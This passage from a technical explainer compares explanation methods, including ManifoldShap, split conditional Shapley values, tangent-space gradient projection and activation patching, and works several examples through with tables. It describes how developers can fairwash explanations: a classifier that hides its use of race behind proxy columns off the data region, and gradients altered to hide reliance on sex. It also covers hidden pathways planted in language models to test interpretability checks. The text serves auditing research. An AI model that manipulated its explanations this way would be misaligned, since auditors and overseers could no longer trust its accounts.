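Conditional values do better when judged on the typical record rather than the worst one. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) measures the distance between two models as their mean squared difference over the data. A small change in the model, by this measure, produces a small average change in the conditional scores, whereas marginal scores can be unstable. This guarantee may be enough for someone who wants to learn about a population, but not for someone whose own record is unusual.

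### Two features with a correlation of 0.85

Taufiq and colleagues tested the methods on the small process described earlier, in which $X_1$ causes $X_2$, and $Y$ equals $X_1$. They estimated a region $\mathcal{Z}$ that contains 99.9% of the data. The original model is $f = x_1$, and the altered model adds $5x_2$ only outside $\mathcal{Z}$.

When $x_2 = 2$ and $x_1$ is unknown, the unrestricted interventional value under the original model is 0 and the conditional value is 1.7, the same as the two means of $Y$ worked out earlier. ManifoldShap, using the exact region, draws $X_1$ as though the features were unrelated but discards values outside the range from 0.05 to 3.35, which leaves an average of 0.83. It therefore still gives $X_2$ some credit, because the value of $X_2$ limits which values of $X_1$ fall inside the region.

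The altered model's output is higher by 10 outside the region, where 52% of the unrestricted draws fall. The interventional value rises from 0 to 5.2, the conditional value rises only to 1.72, and ManifoldShap stays at 0.83.

The researchers computed Shapley values for 500 records and counted how often $X_2$ received the larger score in absolute size:

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
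| interventional, no region | 0% | over 50% |
| conditional | over 30% | over 10% |
| Joint Baseline, random version | about 20% | over 10% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The conditional result for the original model follows from the scores, which are $x_1 - 0.425x_2$ and $0.425x_2$. $X_2$ ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.85x_2$, which happens for $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi$, or 32%, of all records. In theory, the alteration should hardly change that share, since few conditional draws leave the region.

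ManifoldShap's increase from 4% to 10% probably comes from errors in estimating the region. If the method and the altered model used exactly the same region, the scores couldn't depend on the alteration.

Two features of the test favour ManifoldShap. First, Taufiq and colleagues take the interventional Shapley values of the true function as the correct answer. By that standard $X_2$ should score zero, so conditional values count as wrong even when they correctly reflect that $X_2$ is informative about $Y$. Second, Taufiq and colleagues report a test error of zero for both models, but the altered model is badly wrong on the one record in a thousand that lies outside the region. Its expected squared error is about 0.2, a fifth of the target's variance. A test set of a few hundred records could easily contain none of these cases.

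They also built a deceptive classifier from the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. Inside the region, the classifier used only race, and outside the region it used two invented columns that mostly copied race. The interventional, conditional and random Joint Baseline methods all ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented column first. This is a strong result, but the classifier switched to the invented columns exactly at the boundary of the explanation's region. An auditor would have to guess where a dishonest developer had put the switch.

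### Robustness against causal accuracy

A smaller region gives ManifoldShap more protection but makes its scores depend more on the region's shape. As the region grows to include everything, ManifoldShap approaches the interventional values and loses that protection. Taufiq and colleagues found that at a correlation of 0.99, where the region is a thin strip, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional values.

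The insurer's four customers are an extreme case. Every spliced combination describes a driver who didn't start at 18, so a region that contains only real customers excludes all the spliced combinations. ManifoldShap then gives age and experience 225 each, the same as the conditional values. In general, ManifoldShap guarantees a score of zero for an unused feature only if the region is a box, meaning that each feature's allowed range doesn't depend on the other features.

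Taufiq and colleagues say that ManifoldShap best approximates the interventional values among averaging methods with subspace robustness, but their proof doesn't single it out. The proof measures how far each method's distribution of inputs is from the interventional one. ManifoldShap reaches the minimum distance, but so does any method that keeps the inputs inside the region and moves the discarded probability to other points inside it.

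A small region can do more harm than ordinary conditioning. In the invented hospital described earlier, doctors treat most severe cases but few mild ones. Suppose a model predicts each group's death rate exactly. Treated mild cases and untreated severe cases each make up 5% of patients, so the smallest region that holds 90% of patients leaves out both.

| Method | Predicted deaths if untreated | Predicted deaths if treated |
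|---|---|---|
| marginal | 30% | 22.5% |
| conditional | 14% | 36.5% |
| ManifoldShap, all patients in the region | 30% | 22.5% |
| ManifoldShap, region with 90% of patients | 10% | 40% |

ManifoldShap gives the true effect of treatment when the region includes every kind of patient. The smaller region excludes the only patients who could show what treatment does at a given severity. ManifoldShap then compares treated severe cases with untreated mild ones, which makes treatment look even more dangerous than the conditional values do.

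### Splitting the score and grouping the features

Michiels and colleagues keep the conditional Shapley value but report it in two parts, one for the direct effect of an input on the output and one for what the input reveals about other features. The direct part is always zero for an input that the model doesn't use. For the insurer's youngest customer, the parts are:

| Formula | Age: direct + dependence | Experience: direct + dependence |
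|---|---|---|
| 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience | 75 + 150 | 150 + 75 |
| 1,460 + 20 × age − 50 × experience | −150 + 375 | 375 − 150 |
| 1,820 − 30 × experience | 0 + 225 | 225 + 0 |

Each pair adds up to 225, so models that agree on the data get the same total, and the parts show how their formulas differ. The parts can show this only because the method evaluates the models off the manifold. To compute the direct part, it fills in the unknown features from records that match the known ones, then inserts the new feature's value whether or not it fits. When no features are known yet, this is the marginal calculation, including its 20-year-old with 32 years of experience. A developer who can manipulate marginal scores can therefore manipulate the direct part too, although the total stays the same.

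Michiels and colleagues tested the direct part on the Boston housing data with a linear model. They imagined a mayor who wants to raise house prices and resets the features with the most negative scores to their averages. Choosing features by their marginal Shapley values raised the predicted price most, followed by the direct parts and then the full conditional values. When the mayor instead reset each feature to its average among otherwise similar towns, choosing by the direct parts raised the predicted price most. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that both results follow from the formulas for linear models. The second kind of change is more realistic, though, because a town's crime rate can't easily fall to the overall average while everything related to it stays the same.

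Miroshnikov and colleagues instead intervene on groups of features. If the groups are independent, any combination of values that occurs in one group can occur with any combination in another. Splicing whole groups then never produces an unrealistic input, and the marginal and conditional values of each group are equal. This meets both demands without a region or a density weight, but it does not score individual features within a group. For the insurer, age and experience would form one group with a score of 450. Real features rarely separate into fully independent groups, so the marginal and conditional values are usually only approximately equal.

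### What these scores reveal about the process

None of these methods can identify a cause from the model and its data. In the process with a correlation of 0.85, ManifoldShap attributes most of the prediction to $X_1$, which does cause $Y$. Suppose instead that $Y$ causes $X_1$, with $X_1 = Y$, while $X_2$ depends on $X_1$ as before. The data, the optimal predictor and the region are all the same, so the scores are too, but setting $X_1$ to 2 would no longer affect $Y$. Taufiq and colleagues measure how accurately the scores reflect the features' causal effect on the model's output, which is the same in both processes.

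ManifoldShap can still support a claim about the distribution. If its region contains only inputs that occur, it gives the same scores to all models that agree on the data, and for an optimal predictor these scores depend only on the distribution and the chosen region. The scores describe the average prediction after recombining the features as if they were unrelated and discarding the combinations outside the region. The conditional value of an optimal classifier, $p(y \mid x_S)$, is much simpler. It is the probability of the outcome given the known features, so someone who wants to know about associations in the data has little reason to use ManifoldShap instead.

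For an optimal classifier, Joint Baseline Shapley is harder to interpret, because its value function becomes the joint density of the class and the spliced input. A feature can get a high score because it makes the class more likely or because it makes the whole record more common, and the two cannot be told apart from the score alone.

ManifoldShap is more useful to an auditor who wants to know how a model responds to its inputs but doesn't trust the model's output on unusual inputs. It can also estimate a causal effect, as it did for the hospital with every kind of patient in the region. But that result depends on the backdoor criterion being met, and a partial dependence plot gives the same answer.

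## Gradients and internal activations of neural networks

Gradient methods, which are common for images, consider only tiny changes to the inputs, whereas Shapley values and permutation importance replace whole feature values. The gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as each input changes while the others stay fixed. For an image, this gives every pixel a score, which researchers display as a heat map. As with the time series discussed earlier, even a tiny change can move an input off the data manifold. For example, brightening a single pixel usually makes an image slightly less like a photograph.

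### The parts of a gradient along and across the data

At each point on a smooth manifold, the tangent space is the set of directions in which a small step stays close to the manifold. On a line, these directions run along the line, and on a sphere, they lie in the plane that touches the sphere at that point. Every gradient is the sum of a part in the tangent space and a part at right angles to it.

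The insurer's customers lie on a line along which age and experience rise together, so the tangent direction adds a year to both. The three premium formulas that agree on these customers have different gradients:

| Formula | Gradient (age, experience) | Part along the data | Part across the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 − 10 × age − 20 × experience | −10, −20 | −15, −15 | 5, −5 |
| 1,460 + 20 × age − 50 × experience | 20, −50 | −15, −15 | 35, −35 |
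| 1,820 − 30 × experience | 0, −30 | −15, −15 | 15, −15 |

The part along the data is the same for all three formulas, because under each one every customer pays 30 less a year later. The data don't determine the other part.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that a classifier's outputs on the data put almost no constraint on its gradient when the manifold has few dimensions. Suppose the data have $D$ inputs but lie on a manifold of $d$ dimensions. For any classifier and any target heat map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and has a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$.

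In their example, a bank's model gives a weight of 0.9 to an applicant's sex and 0.1 to income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 40% of income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the model without changing any decision. The gradient becomes 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so sex looks unimportant. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold gives about 0.90 for sex, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes in both versions of the model. The projected gradient therefore gives taxes some credit even though the original model doesn't use them, as conditional Shapley values do.

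Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers whose heat maps showed the number 42 whatever the picture. The classifiers' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. After the heat maps were projected onto an estimated tangent space, those of the original and manipulated networks were similar. Estimating the tangent space takes a lot of computation. It took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small colour photographs.

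### How well heat maps align with real images

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) propose that a heat map is more structured and explanatory when more of it lies in the tangent space. They measure how much lies there by dividing the length of the part in the tangent space by the length of the whole. For the three premium formulas, the fractions are 0.95, 0.39 and 0.71.

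To find the tangent space of a set of images, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few latent variables and then rebuilds it. Small changes to the latent variables change the rebuilt image in realistic ways, and these changes span the tangent space. For handwritten digits, they used the autoencoder to generate a new dataset, so they knew its manifold exactly. For more complex images, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions of real images, so those tangent spaces are estimates. The datasets included handwritten letters, small colour photographs, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

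Even random noise lies partly in the tangent space. With $k$ latent variables and $d$ pixels, the expected fraction of its length in that space is about $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is about 0.1 for the generated digits, with their 10 latent variables and 1,024 pixels. The average fraction was 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.40 for Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. A fraction of 0.31 means that only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in the tangent space.

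Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had higher fractions than the plain gradient on every dataset, although none of the three was best on all of them. Bordt and colleagues report that every method beat the random baseline on every dataset. The X-ray result is doubtful, because they give a baseline of 0.20, but their 7,168 latent variables and 57,344 pixels imply 0.35, and the X-ray fractions they plot run only from about 0.15 to 0.40.

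They then asked 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning, to compare pairs of images. Each student could also answer that the two images were similar.

| Comparison | Chose the less aligned image | Chose the more aligned image | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: part across the data or part along it, which is more structured? | 0 | 580 | 600 |
| Digits: two heat maps of the same image, which is more structured? | 143 | 315 | 600 |
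| Photographs: gradient or Input × Gradient, which better highlights the object? | 36 | 217 | 300 |

This is good evidence that people see more structure in heat maps that lie closer to the tangent space. But none of the questions were about what the network had used to classify the image. A heat map could outline a horse perfectly even if the network had relied on the grass.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes, can improve alignment. It raised the average fraction for the digits from 0.31 to 0.68. Bordt and colleagues prove that high accuracy alone does not ensure alignment, using a classifier that makes no errors. Its data lie on a staircase-shaped curve that runs alternately along the first coordinate and along the others. The class depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive, so the gradient always points along that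 coordinate. On about half of the curve, this direction is perpendicular to the curve, so projecting the gradient onto the curve leaves nothing. The part of the gradient along the data can therefore miss a feature that the classifier relies on everywhere.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain why robust networks have more recognisable heat maps. They prove that, for very small random changes, a gradient lies along the manifold to the same degree that the output is robust to changes off it. They also revise the earlier hypothesis, arguing that the gradient of an optimal classifier lies in a smaller region, the signal manifold, which contains only the parts of an image that bear on its class. If the backgrounds in photographs of cats and dogs are unrelated to the animal, an optimal classifier's gradient should exclude them, however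 much they vary.

If so, an optimal classifier's gradient would show which pixels are associated with the class. But this requires the background to be uninformative even in combination with the animal. In the earlier suppressor example, age is unrelated to the disease and so would count as background, yet the optimal predictor, $x_1 - x_2$, has a gradient of −1 for age.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

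An attribution can resemble the data without depending on the network. Bordt and colleagues give the extreme example of a random direction in the tangent space, which looks structured but is unrelated to any classifier. They conclude that a good explanation must align with the tangent space, but that this alignment is not sufficient.

Bordt and colleagues also ranked pixels from the data alone, without a classifier, by how much each pixel lies in the tangent space. They tested this ranking on a standard benchmark, in which researchers remove the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy it loses. On the digits, the ranking did better than every explanation method. Because the benchmark involves retraining, it measures where the information is in the images, not which pixels the original network used. They note that the ranking would fail if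 the images also contained irrelevant objects.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a heat map reflects more than the image. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back. If the heat map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network, which memorises over 95% of the wrong labels but does no better than guessing on new images. A heat map that is the same for this network as for the original can't describe the relationship between images and labels.

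The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heat maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training.

Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the pixel scores from Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients, but the sizes of the scores stayed similar and the outline of a bird remained visible. Both methods multiply by the image, so the image's structure appears in the heat map whatever the network does. Input × Gradient was also the best-aligned method on the digits and the colour photographs. Some of its alignment, and some of the students' preference for it, may therefore come from the image rather than the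 classifier.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that randomizing a network's weights changed the explanations from every method it tested that leaves the backward calculation unmodified. Researchers still use this randomization test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, and a wrong explanation can depend on them too.

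Training aligns a network's gradients with the data manifold to some extent regardless of the labels. Bordt and colleagues found that the gradients of an untrained network were no better aligned than noise. Alignment rose quickly in early training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Their experiment with random labels indicates that a network learns some of the manifold's structure without meaningful labels. A well-aligned gradient is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned how the images relate to their classes.

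### Activation patching

Other researchers study how a network computes its output by changing its internal values. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and let the altered run continue. For example, a language model might continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are". A researcher replaces the model's internal state at "keys" with its state at "key" in "The key near the cabinet". If the model now continues with "is", the researcher infers that its choice of verb depends on information in this state about whether the subject is plural.

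Variants include mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between singular and plural states, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction spread over many neurons and replaces only the value along it. Researchers usually use these methods to draw conclusions about the mechanism the network uses on ordinary inputs, so it matters whether the network could reach the altered state on such an input.

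Patching neurons often produces a state that the network wouldn't naturally reach, according to Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$, including one state at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex regions, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem. ManifoldShap needed the same shape to guarantee that unused inputs score zero, because splicing inputs combines coordinates in the same way as patching neurons.

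They also tested mean-difference patching, DAS and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an internal state from learned features, on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For all three, the difference between altered and natural states was larger than the difference between two samples of natural states. This shows that the distribution as a whole moved, but not what share of individual states left the natural region.

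### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Leaving the natural region doesn't always matter. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so adding $v$ doesn't change that layer's result. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for most claims about what the layer computes. Divergence becomes pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the run when the state is altered.

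They illustrate this with a small three-unit network that assigns class A if the units' total is positive. Class A and class B each have two natural states, and the researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each class B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| both natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
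| first B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches produce class A, as the researcher hoped. But the first works only through unit 3, which no natural state activates, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

Hidden pathways can also change later behaviour. Grant and colleagues extend the network so that its answer depends on a context value. With the first patched state, the answer switches to a third class, C, when this value passes 0.75, whereas a natural state would not produce class C below 1. A researcher who tested the patch only at low values would miss the difference.

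Their remedy is to add a penalty while DAS learns its direction. The penalty measures the distance between each patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate. In a simulated task, training with this penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set.

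Grant and colleagues warn that a hidden pathway may still be active when the divergence is smaller. Aiming for an average of natural states can also fail, because the average can lie off the manifold. In their three-unit network, the average of the two natural class A states gives a total of 0, so the network doesn't assign it to class A.

### Whether distance reveals the wrong mechanism

Grant and colleagues left open how to tell pernicious divergence from the harmless kind. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in September 2026 by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

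$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u^\top x - b),$$

where $x$ is the internal state at a later layer, $u$ is a direction, and $b$ is slightly above the highest value of $u^\top x$ on any test sentence. The unit therefore outputs zero on every test sentence and leaves the model's answers unchanged. After each intervention, the researchers switched the pathways off. If a successful intervention then failed, it had produced the right answer by the wrong mechanism.

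Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in total, including those on unmodified models. The models with planted pathways had two tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen then scored various measures on whether they gave higher values to wrong-mechanism successes than to genuine ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range of scores across models, tasks and types of pathway, with separate ranges for pathways that push some neuron outside its natural range and pathways that only create unusual combinations of normal values.

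| Measure | Some neuron leaves its range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| distance from natural states, where the patch is made | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| distance from natural states, in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| decision lost after forcing later neurons into their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| the same, after moving later states to a local manifold | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

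Distance from the manifold at the point of intervention did not predict whether an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, distance predicted this worse than chance for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can be enough to trigger a hidden pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. The result depends partly on the experimental design, since the planted units switch on just beyond the natural range.

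The third measure tests whether the decision depends on unnatural activity, which is closer to the real question than distance is. Its high scores in the first column are not surprising, because the planted pathways push neurons outside their range, which is what the measure checks for. The second column is a harder test, and no measure was reliable on it.

DAS tended to find the planted pathways by itself. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In the smallest model, Liu and Chen added a penalty for moving later layers away from their natural states, which cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5% and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But even with the penalty, when DAS could not use the directions that normally carry the information, at least 92% of its remaining pronoun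 successes relied on hidden pathways.

In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The one exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task did so in one setting. These are only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes, since nobody knows the true mechanism there. The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of activations.

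### Why the manifold plays a different role inside a network

Restricting an explanation to realistic inputs makes all models that agree on the data look alike, so the explanation describes the data more and the model less. Restricting patches to natural internal states does not do this, because those states depend on the network's weights as well as on the data. For example, two language models may always choose the same verb, but at a given layer one may hold the information that determines the verb at the subject and the other at the last word. Replacing the complete state at one word with a natural state from another sentence can reveal this difference. Restricting patches in this way helps justify claims about how the model reaches its answers on ordinary inputs.

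The cost is the same in both settings, because variables that always move together cannot be separated without leaving the manifold. Grant and colleagues give an example with four neurons and the output

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4,$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal on every natural input. One natural state is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, with an output of 1, and another is $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, with an output of −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second state into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and an output of −1. The patch flips the decision, so $h_2$ appears to control it. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together keeps them equal and leaves the output at 1, which correctly shows that the pair has no effect on natural decisions.

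But patches that keep the two neurons equal can't show how the network uses either one. Weights of 5 and −5 would give the same output as weights of 0 and 0 on every natural state, just as three premium formulas gave the same bills to customers who had all started driving at 18. To find out whether the network uses $h_2$, a researcher has to change it alone or inspect the weights. Grant and colleagues accept that some claims require such interventions, and that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim.
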